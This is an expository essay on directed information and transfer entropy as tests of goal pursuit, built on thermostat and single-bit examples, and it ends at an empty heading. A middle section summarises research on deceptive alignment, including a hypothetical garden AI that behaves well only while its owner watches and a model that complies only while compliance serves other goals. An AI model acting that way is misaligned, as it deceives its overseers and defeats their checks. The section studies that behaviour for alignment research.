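# Directed information and transfer entropy as tests of whether a system steers toward a goal

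## What it means to steer toward a goal rather than reflect it

Directed information and transfer entropy are measures from information theory, the mathematics of signals and uncertainty. They measure, in bits, how much one changing signal helps predict another, with a separate value for each direction. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) lists uses in neural recordings, gene networks, control engineering and gambling. The measures might also be used to study goals. If a system pursues a goal, influence should run from the goal to the part of the world that the goal is about, and directional measures of influence look like a way to check this.

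The check must separate pursuing a goal from things that resemble it to work. A thermostat and the screen beside it both carry information about the set temperature. The screen shows the setting exactly, and the room's temperature indicates it to within a degree or so, but only the thermostat acts on the room. If a window blows open in January, the thermostat runs the heater for longer, while the screen still shows 20°C.

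The set temperature here is the goal signal, G, the variable that carries the goal. The room's temperature is the state, S, the part of the world (or of the system) that the goal is about. For the screen, the state is the number it displays. The open window is a disturbance, D, any influence on the state other than the system's own action. A system steers toward a goal, or pursues it, when its actions bring the state to the goal and correct for disturbances that push the state away. A system only reflects a goal if it carries information about the goal without doing this.

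Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) drew this distinction in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. Correlation alone would also include the screen, because its digits correlate with the dial. They also required negative feedback, in which signals from the goal restrain output that would otherwise overshoot it. A target-seeking torpedo met their criteria, but a clock did not because its hands, however orderly their motion, move toward no final condition.

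Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, treats disturbances as central to control. He describes a control system as keeping what it senses at a reference value by varying its output to oppose disturbances. He complained, among other things, that the control diagrams psychologists had inherited from Wiener showed no disturbances.

### Bits, and what two signals share

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable before anyone looks at it. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

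H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A warning lamp that lights in 10% of steps has 0.469 bits, because someone who always guesses "off" will usually be right. A dial that nobody ever turns has an entropy of zero.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Take a doorbell with a loose wire. In any given minute there is an even chance that somebody presses the button, and the bell rings on half of the presses and never otherwise. The bell therefore rings in a quarter of the minutes, which gives it an entropy of 0.811 bits. Someone who can see the button is left with a fair coin's worth of doubt when there is a press and with none when there isn't, so 0.5 bits on average. The button gives 0.811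 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about the bell.

Now start from the bell. The button has an entropy of 1 bit. A ring settles the matter completely. Silence, which fills three quarters of the minutes, leaves a one-in-three chance of a press, or 0.918 bits of doubt, and the average over both cases is 0.689. So the bell gives 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 bits about the button, the same figure as before. It has to be the same, because an equivalent formula for mutual information is

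I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))],

and swapping X and Y in it changes nothing.

Yet the influence runs one way, from button to bell. Like *Directed Information*, *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) warns against reading mutual information as a causal flow, because that would imply an equal flow backwards through a channel that only runs forwards. Longer records don't solve this problem by themselves. Tsur and colleagues give the example of n fair coin flips and a second sequence in which each entry equals the next flip of the first. The two sequences share n − 1 bits, and they would share the same number if the shift went the other way. Directed information and transfer entropy are attempts to fix this by taking account of which value came earlier.

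Both are built out of one further quantity, conditional mutual information:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is the information Y adds about X for someone who already knows Z. Suppose a dial has two equally common settings, and two screens both display its setting. The screens share 1 bit of information, but they share 0 bits for someone who can see the dial, because that person already knows what both screens show. Conditioning can also increase the shared information. Suppose a staircase light has one switch at the top and one at the bottom, each independently up or down with equal probability, and the light is on exactly when the switches differ. The position of one switch gives 0 bits about the other, but it gives 1 bit to someone who can see whether the light is on, because the light and one switch together determine the other switch. The light's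 state is the exclusive-or of the two switches, written X⊕Y, which is 0 when the two bits are equal and 1 when they differ.

### Setting a variable from outside

None of these formulas represents causes. Judea Pearl's theory of causality represents them using interventions. An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable to the value x from outside, which cuts the variable off from its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) treats imposing values in this way as central to measuring a causal effect.

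If an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to press the doorbell's button, the bell still carries 0.311 bits about the button. If the experimenter instead tosses a coin to decide whether to ring the bell by hand, the ringing doesn't affect whether visitors press the button, so the mutual information is 0. Interventional information flow is mutual information computed in this way, from the distributions that interventions produce. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) defines a version of it as the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable when someone sets another. Unlike ordinary mutual information, this measure is not symmetric.

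Interventions also show when two variables are dependent but neither influences the other. In an example from Tsur and colleagues, X and Y are both copies of a third variable, Z. Observing X is enough to predict Y perfectly, but setting X by hand doesn't change the distribution of Y, so P(Y | do(X=x)) = P(Y).

### Copies, common causes and goals fitted afterwards

A system can reflect a goal in at least three ways, and they fail to be steering for different reasons.

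The goal signal does influence the screen, as anyone can confirm by turning the dial, but the screen only copies the signal. It doesn't correct errors, so if a faulty segment turns a 0 into an 8, nothing in the screen changes it back.

A goal signal and a state can also share a cause. Suppose that at six each working morning, an office building's timetable turns the temperature dial up to 20°C and, over a separate wire, opens a vent that lets in warm air from the server room. An observer would see the goal (the dial setting) change and the state (the room temperature) follow a few minutes later, even though the dial is connected to nothing. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that pursuing a goal means having a particular causal effect on the environment. They prove that their measure of goal-directedness is zero whenever a system's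 decisions have no causal path to the thing the goal concerns.

Somebody can also fit a goal to the state afterwards. If a caretaker turns the dial to whatever the thermometer reads, the two will match perfectly, but only because the temperature determines the dial setting. Theorists can likewise fit a goal to behaviour after the fact. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* recounts the well-known observation that any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function, even that of a creature that just twitches. One such function assigns 1 to whatever the creature does in each situation and 0 to everything else.

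In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) describe a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but only by accident. They propose a counterfactual test to exclude such cases. An agent would act differently if its actions affected the world differently, whereas the rock would stay the same in a wider pipe. The test is demanding. A thermostat would not adapt if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues accept that it is not an agent unless its designers are counted as part of the system. Steering is a weaker requirement. To steer, the thermostat has to correct for open windows, but it need not adapt to new wiring.

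Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, extend the worry about fitted goals to conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and the same run fits each description. Their conclusion seems too strong for cases where the goal signal exists before the outcome does. A dial reading or an instruction in a prompt has a definite value at a definite time, and an analyst who wrote it down in advance cannot revise it after seeing the result. The objection still applies to the choice of variable, because someone has to decide that the dial is the goal signal when the tenant's comfort might have served as well.

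### Where an AI system's goal can go missing

This question matters in practice for AI systems because people give them goals in words and then have to judge whether they pursue them. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from the lack of an established method for attributing goals to such systems. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, move through a text grid toward a goal square. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, and the probes recovered a rough map that included the goal's approximate location.

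A successful probe is evidence of mutual information between the goal and the model's internals. A probe would also succeed on the thermostat's screen, so its success can't by itself establish that the model pursues the goal. Arghal and colleagues also compared the model's moves with the decoded map and found them broadly consistent. They point out that behaviour can also mislead, because a system with other goals may do what people ask for as long as that is useful to it.

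Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, uses mutual information to locate where an AI system goes wrong. The model has four variables: the goal a human intends, the AI's actual goal, the AI's behaviour, and whether anyone is observing. In the ideal case, the actual goal shares nearly all its information with both the intended goal and the behaviour, and the behaviour doesn't depend on observation once the actual goal is known. Two different failures can occur, one at each link in the chain from intended goal to actual goal to behaviour.

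Young illustrates them with two gardens whose owners both want native plants in a natural arrangement. Alpha, the AI tending one garden, came out of training with a different notion of beauty. It plants imported tulips in perfect hexagons and proudly explains why. Young calls this loss between the intended goal and the actual one goal drift. It can be recognised because I(intended; actual) falls far below the entropy of the intended goal, while Alpha's behaviour matches its actual goal whether or not anyone is there.

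Beta, in the other garden, understands the owner, but its own goal is to save computation, which a plain field of grass does best. It plants native flowers when the owner visits and goes back to grass when the owner leaves. Here information is lost between the actual goal and the behaviour, but only under observation, so I(actual; behaviour) is much lower when someone is watching. During a visit, Beta's behaviour carries more information about the owner's goal than about its own. This is Young's formal version of deceptive alignment, in which a system acts as its overseers wish in order to serve some other end.

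An owner who visits only occasionally may be unable to tell which failure has occurred, and the remedies differ. Clearer instructions might help Alpha, while Beta needs inspections at unpredictable times. Knowing where the loss occurs is therefore more useful than knowing only that a system is "misaligned".

However, the definitions work only for a population of gardens, or of training runs, across which the goals vary. In the story, Beta has one fixed goal. A variable with a single value has zero entropy, so the goal shares 0 bits with Beta's behaviour whether or not Beta is observed, and the signature of deception disappears. Alpha's owner also has only one intended goal, so that goal's entropy is zero, and the information it shares with Alpha's behaviour cannot fall far below that. The same problem affects Young's proposed experiment, in which a simple learning agent collects one kind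 of item under evaluation and a secret, better-rewarded kind in deployment, because each of the two goals has a single value.

Young also acknowledges that nobody can read a language model's actual goal directly and that the framework is correlational, and defers causal modelling to later work. This leaves open whether an AI's behaviour shares information with a goal because the AI pursues it or for one of the reasons that apply to screens, timetables and caretakers.

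### Six test systems

Single-bit systems are enough to distinguish these cases, and they let us compute every measure exactly. In the systems below, the goal signal G is a fair coin flip at each step unless the table gives another rule. The percentage is how often the state matches the goal signal from one step earlier. For the dial, the state influences the goal signal, so the percentage is how often the goal signal matches the state from one step earlier. The mutual information is for the same pair of values.

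| System | Rule | Match | Mutual information | Relation to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servo | next S = A⊕D, with action A = G⊕(estimate of D); the estimate is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of D | 90% | 0.531 bits | steers toward it |
| Display | next S = G⊕D, with no sensing of D; D = 1 in 10% of steps | 90% | 0.531 bits | copies it |
| Dial | next G = S, with S a fair coin | 100% | 1 bit | the goal follows the state |
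| Common-cause pair | a fair coin C reaches G after one step and S after two | 100% | 1 bit | shares a cause with it |
| Avoider | the servo, aimed at the opposite of G | 10% | 0.531 bits | steers away from it |
| Fixed-goal servo | the servo, with a G that never changes | 90% | 0 bits | steers toward it |

In the servo, a disturbance of 1 flips the state. The servo estimates whether a flip is coming and, if so, flips its own action in advance, so that the two cancel and S lands on G. Engineers call this feedforward, and a strict reader of Rosenblueth and colleagues might refuse to call it purposeful. A real thermostat instead measures the room and corrects the error afterward. The simplification keeps the correction for disturbances, which matters here, and leaves out the dynamics of heating a room.

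Mutual information is misleading about the last two systems in the table, in opposite ways. The avoider brings about the wrong state nine times in ten, and an observer can infer the goal from a reliably wrong state as well as from a reliably right one. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out more generally, in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, that mutual information between a goal and what follows does not depend on whether the goal is met. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has a similar property, since a policy that does as badly as possible by a goal can score as high as one that does as well as possible. Young's test for goal drift has the same problem. If an AI's actual goal were always the reverse of the intended one, the two goals would share all their information and the test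 would show no drift.

The fixed-goal servo reaches its goal as often as the ordinary servo, but it scores zero for the same reason Beta does. A thermostat that a household sets once in October and leaves alone all winter also scores zero over that period.

The most troublesome pair is the servo and the display. Write E for the servo's error, which is 1 when its estimate of D is wrong. The estimate is then D⊕E, and

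next S = A⊕D = G⊕(D⊕E)⊕D = G⊕E,

because two flips by D cancel. The display's rule is next S = G⊕D. E in the servo and D in the display are each 1 in 10% of steps, and each is independent of G. Let them also be independent from one step to the next. Then both systems produce the same joint distribution of the goal signal and the next state:

| | next S = 0 | next S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| G = 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
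| G = 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits for both systems. They also agree over whole histories of G and S, however long, so any quantity computed from those histories, including directed information and transfer entropy, is the same for both. Intervening on the goal signal does not distinguish the systems either, because setting G to 1 produces a state of 1 in 90% of steps in both the servo and the display.

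A servo that always estimates "no disturbance" is just a display, because its action always equals G. If disturbances occur in 10% of steps, its estimate is still right 90% of the time. The requirement that errors be independent of D rules this servo out, since it cancels no disturbances, whereas the real servo cancels nine in ten. The two differ only in how the action varies with D, and a record of G and S includes neither the action nor D.

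## How directed information and transfer entropy are defined

Directed information and transfer entropy both measure how much one signal improves the prediction of another, compared with a prediction from that other signal's own past alone.

### From conversations to feedback channels

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, mostly modelled communication as one-way, from a source through a noisy channel to a receiver. In the 1960s the German communications engineer Hans Marko extended the theory to two parties who influence each other. Tsur and colleagues describe his setting as a dialogue in which each person produces a stream of symbols. Marko called the uncertainty about a person's next symbol, given that person's own past symbols, the total information. Knowing the other person's past symbols as well usually reduces this uncertainty, and Marko called what remains the free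 information. The difference between the two is the other person's contribution, or "directed transinformation". Hidaka (2012), in *Characterizing Multivariate Information Flows*, writes out the resulting balance for records of finite length, in which the information flowing into each party equals the information flowing out, like electric current at a junction.

Marko applied this to a pair of monkeys, treating their actions as the symbols. He found two patterns of dominance. In the one he called "dictator", one animal produced more free information than the other and had more influence on it. In the "hero" pattern, the two produced about the same amount of free information, but influence was still stronger in one direction.

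James Massey took up the idea in 1990 to solve a problem with feedback channels, in which the sender sees what the receiver got and can choose the next symbol accordingly. Mutual information is misleading here. Suppose a broken line outputs a random bit regardless of its input, and the sender re-sends the last bit that came out. Every input then equals the previous output, so the mutual information between inputs and outputs is almost 1 bit per step, although no message can get through. The dial has the same structure, with the state as the random output and the goal signal as the input that copies it.

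Massey replaced mutual information with directed information. He showed that its maximum per symbol is an upper bound on the rate at which a channel with feedback can carry messages. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who compares the definitions in *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021), notes that Massey modestly called his definition a "slight modification" of Marko's.

### Massey's sum

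Massey defined the directed information from a sequence X to a sequence Y as

I(X^n → Y^n) = Σ I(X^t; Y_t | Y^{t−1}), summed over t = 1, …, n.

Y_t is the value of Y at step t. A superscript stands for a history, so X^t means X_1, X_2, …, X_t, and Y^{t−1} means every value of Y before step t. If X is the goal signal and Y is the state, each term in the sum is the number of bits that the goal signal, up to and including step t, adds about the state at step t once you know all the earlier states.

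Gerhard Kramer later gave the definition a more convenient form. An ordinary conditional probability, P(y^n | x^n), uses the whole record of X to predict each value of Y, including values of X that had not yet occurred. Kramer's causal conditioning, written with a double bar, allows only the values available at the time:

P(y^n ‖ x^n) = Π P(y_t | y^{t−1}, x^t).

The corresponding entropy is H(Y^n ‖ X^n) = Σ H(Y_t | Y^{t−1}, X^t). Directed information and mutual information now differ in a single symbol:

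I(X^n → Y^n) = H(Y^n) − H(Y^n ‖ X^n),

I(X^n; Y^n) = H(Y^n) − H(Y^n | X^n).

Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about Y from using the whole record of X at every step, including later values, while directed information uses only the values of X up to each step. Knowing the later values never increases uncertainty on average, so directed information never exceeds mutual information.

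The gap between them has a meaning of its own. Amblard and Michel (2012), in *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory*, set out the derivation, which starts by splitting the joint distribution into two causally conditioned factors:

P(x^n, y^n) = P(y^n ‖ x^n) · P(x^n ‖ y^{n−1}).

The factor for Y describes how Y responds to X, and the factor for X describes the feedback from Y to X. The feedback factor stops at y^{n−1} because Massey's convention puts X before Y within each step. Dividing both sides by P(x^n)P(y^n), taking logarithms and averaging gives

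I(X^n; Y^n) = I(X^n → Y^n) + I(Y^{n−1} → X^n).

The mutual information between X and Y is the sum of a forward part, which is the directed information from X to Y, and a backward part. Neither can be negative. The backward part is zero exactly when Y's past does not improve a prediction of the next X from X's own past, meaning there is no feedback from Y to X. The directed information then equals the mutual information.

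Researchers testing whether a system pursues goals may draw the goals at random before a trial starts, as they might with a set of prompts. The state can't influence a goal that already exists, so there is no feedback, and the directed information from goal to state equals the mutual information between the two histories. Directed information can be smaller than mutual information only if the state can affect the goal signal.

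### Schreiber's transfer entropy

The physicist Thomas Schreiber reached a similar measure in 2000 from the study of chaotic systems. Researchers in that field often gave mutual information a direction by delaying one of the signals. Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, considered this somewhat arbitrary, because a delay does not separate information that passes between two systems from information that both hold because of a shared history. He proposed to measure how far the source's past changes the target's transition probabilities, meaning the probabilities of its next value given its recent ones. Amblard and Michel point out that econometricians had published much the same quantity in 1987, but the name "transfer entropy" is Schreiber's. Written as a conditional mutual information, it is

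T(X → Y) = I(Y_{t+1}; X_t^{(l)} | Y_t^{(k)}),

where X_t^{(l)} stands for the last l values of X up to step t, and Y_t^{(k)} for the last k values of Y. Despite the name, it is not an entropy, as Shalizi grumbles.

Schreiber tested transfer entropy on a ring of 100 simple chaotic systems, each influencing only the next. He recorded each system as a single bit, according to whether its value was above or below one half. The delayed mutual information between neighbours was zero in both directions, but transfer entropy was positive in the direction of the coupling and indistinguishable from zero in the other. With a different chaotic rule and a particular coupling strength, the ring settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. The mutual information between neighbours was then 1 bit, but transfer entropy was zero because each system's own past was enough to predict it.

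Schreiber also analysed the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient with apnoea. The delayed mutual information was nearly the same in both directions, but over a wide range of resolutions transfer entropy was greater from heart to breath than in reverse. This fitted the patient's breathing pattern, which came in bursts that seemed to begin when the heart rate crossed a threshold. Schreiber added that both signals could instead be responding to a common trigger.

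Transfer entropy differs from directed information in three ways. It refers to one step, while Massey's sum grows with the length of the record. It uses a limited stretch of history, while Massey's terms use all of it. And it leaves out the source's present value. The last difference is exact, because each of Massey's terms splits in two:

I(X^t; Y_t | Y^{t−1}) = I(X^{t−1}; Y_t | Y^{t−1}) + I(X_t; Y_t | X^{t−1}, Y^{t−1}).

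The first term on the right is a transfer entropy with unlimited history. The second, which Amblard and Michel call the instantaneous information exchange, is the information the two present values share once both pasts are known. This term is the same in both directions, so adding the directed information from X to Y to the directed information from Y to X, with present values included in both, counts it twice, and the sum can exceed the mutual information.

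Limiting the history can cause two kinds of error. If a boiler takes three steps to respond to a randomly changing thermostat setting, a transfer entropy that includes only the latest setting (l = 1) will be zero. If k is too small, transfer entropy can instead be too high, because information in the target's own older values can appear to come from the source. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* therefore recommends letting k grow without limit in principle, though real data never allow it.

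### The link to Granger causality

Both measures are related to an older one in economics. Norbert Wiener, who had helped to define purposeful behaviour in 1943, suggested in 1956 that one series causes another if its past improves predictions of the other. His example, which Amblard and Michel quote, was the temperature at 9 a.m. in Boston and in Albany, which lies to the west. Weather there generally moves from west to east, so Albany's past temperatures should help more in forecasting Boston's than Boston's would in forecasting Albany's.

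The economist Clive Granger turned this into a statistical test. An analyst forecasts Y from its own past with a linear regression, then again with the past of X included. The usual measure of Granger causality is F = ln(v₁/v₂), where v₁ is the variance of the errors in the first forecast and v₂ is the variance of the errors in the second.

Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) proved in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that F is exactly twice the transfer entropy when all the variables are jointly Gaussian, meaning that they follow a multivariate bell curve. A Gaussian variable with variance v has entropy ½ ln(2πe·v), measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Transfer entropy is the uncertainty about Y given its own past minus the uncertainty given both pasts, so the constants cancel and leave ½ ln(v₁/v₂), which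 is half of F. If adding the thermostat's past settings reduces the error variance of a temperature forecast from 4 to 1, then F = ln 4 ≈ 1.386, and the transfer entropy is 0.693 nats, or 1 bit.

The equivalence between Granger causality and transfer entropy does not hold for all systems. For example, suppose a button toggles a lamp, so that next S = S⊕G, and the button has an even chance of being pressed at each step. Neither the lamp's current state nor the button correlates with the lamp's next state, so a linear regression on both finds nothing and F = 0. The transfer entropy is 1 bit, because anyone who knows whether the lamp is on can predict its next state perfectly by watching the button. Barnett and colleagues note that transfer entropy is always above zero when Granger causality is.

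They also warn that neither measure can identify physical causes unambiguously, because that requires an experiment that perturbs the system. Even when the direction of influence is right, its estimated size can be misleading. In *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026) prove that in a linear system of two variables with one-way influence, Granger causality understates the source's actual effect by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between source and target.

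### The servo, the display and the dial

In the servo, the state at step t equals the previous goal signal, flipped by an error 10% of the time: S_t = G_{t−1}⊕E_{t−1}. The goal signal is a fresh coin flip at every step, so earlier states don't help predict the next one, and H(S_t | S^{t−1}) = 1 bit. If the history of the goal signal is also known, only the error is uncertain, which leaves 0.469 bits. The goal signal therefore adds 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about the state at each step.

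The first state in a record depends on a goal signal from before the record began, so it contributes nothing, and the directed information over n steps is 0.531(n − 1) bits. The transfer entropy is 0.531 bits, and one step of history is enough to calculate it. Both measures are zero in the other direction because the goal signal is a coin flip, which past states do not help predict. In Marko's terms, the state has 1 bit of total information per step, of which 0.531 bits come from the goal signal and 0.469 bits are free.

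The display gives the same values, but the dial does not. Its rule is G_t = S_{t−1}, so in a ten-step record the settings G_1 to G_10 repeat the states S_0 to S_9. Someone who can read all ten settings at once can reconstruct every recorded state except the last. This reduces their uncertainty from 10 bits to 1, so the mutual information is 9 bits. Someone who has to predict each state as it arrives has seen only settings that copy earlier states, which they already knew. Their uncertainty stays at 10 bits, so the directed information from goal to state is 0. In the other direction, each setting after the first would be a fair coin flip to someone who knew only the earlier settings, but the previous state determines it completely. The directed information from state to goal is therefore 9 bits over ten steps, or 1 bit for each step after the first. Transfer entropy is also 0 bits from goal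 to state and 1 bit from state to goal. Both measures show that the goal followed the state.

The splitting law is easier to see when influence runs both ways. Suppose a caretaker watches the display and keeps setting the goal signal to whatever it shows, but gets it wrong a quarter of the time. The display's own rule is unchanged. Each state is now a copy of the state two steps earlier, passed through the caretaker and the display, and the chance that exactly one of them flipped it is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. Given only the past states, the next state therefore has 0.881 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the goal signal as well reduces this to 0.469, so the forward part is 0.412 bits per step. Similarly, the goal signal has 0.881 bits of uncertainty given its own past, and 0.811 given the states too, so the backward part is 0.070 bits.

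| System | Mutual information per step | Goal to state | State to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servo | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits | 0 bits |
| Display | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits | 0 bits |
| Dial | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Display with caretaker | 0.482 bits | 0.412 bits | 0.070 bits |

The caretaker lowered the display's forward figure from 0.531 to 0.412 bits without changing the display. The state's own past now predicts part of what only the goal signal could predict before, and both measures include only what the goal signal adds to that prediction. A forward figure therefore depends on how the goals arise as well as on the system that receives them.

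The success with the dial also depends on accurate timing. Suppose the caretaker reads the thermometer and turns the dial within the same minute, and a logger records both once a minute. The log then shows G_t = S_t. Massey's convention places the goal signal first within each step, so the directed information from goal to state is 1 bit per step and the backward part is zero, the reverse of what happened. Transfer entropy is zero in both directions, which is less misleading but still misses the influence. Logging every few seconds would solve the problem.

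The problem is worse if an analyst backdates the goal, by watching a system, deciding afterwards what its goal must have been, and entering that goal at the step before each outcome. The record then has G_t = S_{t+1}, and both measures give 1 bit per step from goal to state and 0 bits from state to goal, a better score than the servo's. The measures can detect a goal fitted to the state only if the record shows when the goal signal actually took its value.

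### What imposing the state removes

These formulas don't involve interventions. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* describes transfer entropy as "a measure of observed (conditional) correlation". However, Raginsky (2011), in *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus*, found that directed information can be rewritten in terms of Pearl's interventions. Shalizi had doubted that any of these measures captured causation, but writes that the paper made him less confident in that view.

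The rewriting uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)],

which is zero if P and Q are the same and grows as Q becomes a worse substitute for P. In Raginsky's definition, the directed information from goal to state is

I(G → S) = Σ P(s) · D( P(G | S=s) ‖ P(G | do(S=s)) ).

This is the average divergence between the goal's probability distribution given an observed state and its distribution when someone sets the state to that value.

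Interfering with the state helps isolate the goal's influence on it. When an experimenter imposes the state, the only dependence left between state and goal is the state's influence on the goal. The comparison therefore removes that influence and keeps all other dependence, including any due to a common cause.

Observing the servo in state 1 makes it 90% likely that the preceding goal signal was 1, but forcing the state to 1 leaves that probability at 50%. The divergence is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits, as before. For the dial, a state of 1 guarantees that the next setting is 1 whether the state arose naturally or was forced, so the two distributions are the same and the divergence is 0. Tsur and colleagues give the general derivation for a pair of time series, in which forcing a whole history is equivalent to Kramer's causal conditioning.

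Raginsky works through three small structures, each with three variables. In a chain, X influences Y and Y influences Z. In a fork, Y influences both X and Z. In a collider, X and Z both influence Y. His values follow directly from the definition:

| | Chain X→Y→Z | Fork X←Y→Z | Collider X→Y←Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to Y | I(X;Y) | 0 | I(X;Y) |
| Y to X | 0 | I(X;Y) | 0 |
| Y to Z | I(Y;Z) | I(Y;Z) | 0 |
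| Z to Y | 0 | 0 | I(Y;Z) |
| X to Z | I(X;Z) | I(X;Z) | 0 |
| Z to X | 0 | I(X;Z) | 0 |

For the chain, let X be a thermostat's setting, Y its heater and Z the room's temperature. Forcing the temperature doesn't change the setting, so P(X | do(Z)) equals P(X), and the divergence between P(X | Z) and P(X | do(Z)) is the full mutual information between X and Z. In the other direction, nothing else in the chain influences the setting, so observing a setting and imposing it imply the same distribution of temperatures, and the divergence is 0. In this example, directed information matches the direction of the causal arrows.

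Directed information also gives the correct result for a collider, in which two independent causes have the same effect. The causes share no information and don't influence each other, so the directed information between them is 0 in both directions.

In the fork, a common cause drives both variables, as when an office timetable turns up a disconnected temperature dial and separately opens a warm-air vent. Observing the room's temperature gives information about the dial, but imposing a temperature does not, so the directed information from dial to temperature equals their full mutual information, I(X;Z). The directed information from temperature to dial also equals I(X;Z). Both directions therefore get the highest score the variables' dependence allows, even though neither variable influences the other.

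In Raginsky's account, if the directed information from goal to state is near zero, observing the state and imposing it have nearly the same implications for the goal, so observation alone reveals the state's effect on the goal. If the directed information equals the mutual information, the state has no effect on the goal, and any dependence between them must run along paths with an arrow pointing toward the state. Such a path could start at the goal or at something that influences both, such as a timetable. A positive value is therefore evidence that the goal was not just fitted to the state, but it doesn't establish that the goal influenced the state.

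A zero in Massey's sum can also be misleading if the record leaves out a common cause. If the hidden coin in the common-cause pair instead reaches the state after one step and the goal signal after two, every goal signal equals the previous state, and the record looks exactly like the dial's. Massey's sum from goal to state is then 0. Raginsky's definition, applied to a model that includes the coin, gives 1 bit per step, because imposing the state would not change the goal signal. The two versions are sure to agree only when the two records contain everything that drives both signals.

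The upper bound set by mutual information also depends on this condition. Suppose the state S equals a hidden fair coin flip U, and the goal signal is S⊕U. The goal signal is then always 0, so its mutual information with the state is 0. If someone instead sets S independently of U, the goal signal becomes a fair coin flip, and Raginsky's definition gives 1 bit, which exceeds the bound.

Recording the common cause is the obvious remedy, and Raginsky proves a theorem about when it works. It restates Pearl's back-door criterion, a rule for calculating the effect of an intervention from observations alone. Let Z be a set of recorded variables that the goal signal does not influence. Then the formula

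P(S | do(G=g)) = Σ P(S | G=g, Z=z) P(z)

is correct exactly when the directed information from state to goal, given Z, is zero. In the office, Z is the timetable. Once the hour is known, the dial's position says nothing more about the temperature, so P(S | G=g, Z=z) is the same for every g, and the formula correctly shows that the dial has no effect. But the calculation needs hours at which somebody has turned the dial off schedule. If the dial always followed the timetable, there would be no observations of a high setting at midnight, and only an experiment could supply them.

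## Where prediction and causal influence come apart

In the office with the disconnected dial, turning the dial at midnight and watching the thermometer would show whether the dial affects the temperature. Transfer entropy and directed information involve no such experiment. They measure prediction, and a goal signal can predict a state it doesn't affect, or completely control a state without improving predictions of it.

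### A common cause, and a measure built on intervention

In the common-cause pair, each flip of a fair coin sets the goal signal one step before it sets the state, so the goal signal's past predicts each state perfectly, while the state's own past doesn't help predict it. The transfer entropy from goal to state is therefore 1 bit, compared with 0.531 bits for the servo. Yet if an experimenter overrides the goal signal, the state still copies the coin.

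Someone with a record of the coin can correct for it by also conditioning on the coin's history. The result is called conditional, or complete, transfer entropy, and it is 0 for this pair. But the record has to be accurate. If it is wrong in 10% of steps, it leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the next state, and the goal signal removes all of it. The complete transfer entropy is then 0.469 bits, nearly as high as the servo's score, even though the goal signal has no influence.

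Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, proposed building the intervention into the measure. They compare this to tracing a river with a dye not normally found in it, so that any dye downstream must have come from the injection. Values that an experimenter imposes at random play the same role as the dye. The analogy is limited because flows of information, unlike flows of water, don't add up. A small injection of noise therefore doesn't reveal the undisturbed flow, and Ay and Polani calculate that flow from a causal model instead.

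Their information flow from X to Y, written F here because I(X → Y) already stands for directed information, is

F(X → Y) = Σ p(x) Σ p(y | do(x)) log₂ [ p(y | do(x)) / Σ p(x′) p(y | do(x′)) ].

Suppose an experimenter picks each value of X as often as it normally occurs, imposes it, and records the Y that follows. F is the mutual information between X and Y in the resulting table. The fraction compares the distribution of Y after one particular setting with its average distribution over all settings. Deleting every "do" from the formula gives ordinary mutual information, as Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2020) point out in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. In the common-cause pair, the state is a fair coin flip whatever value the experimenter imposes on the goal signal, so the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the flow is 0 bits.

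Ay and Polani also prove that if the flow from X to Y is positive, some chain of causal arrows leads from X to Y. Positive transfer entropy or directed information does not guarantee such a chain. However, the flow can be zero even when a chain exists.

### Perfect copying

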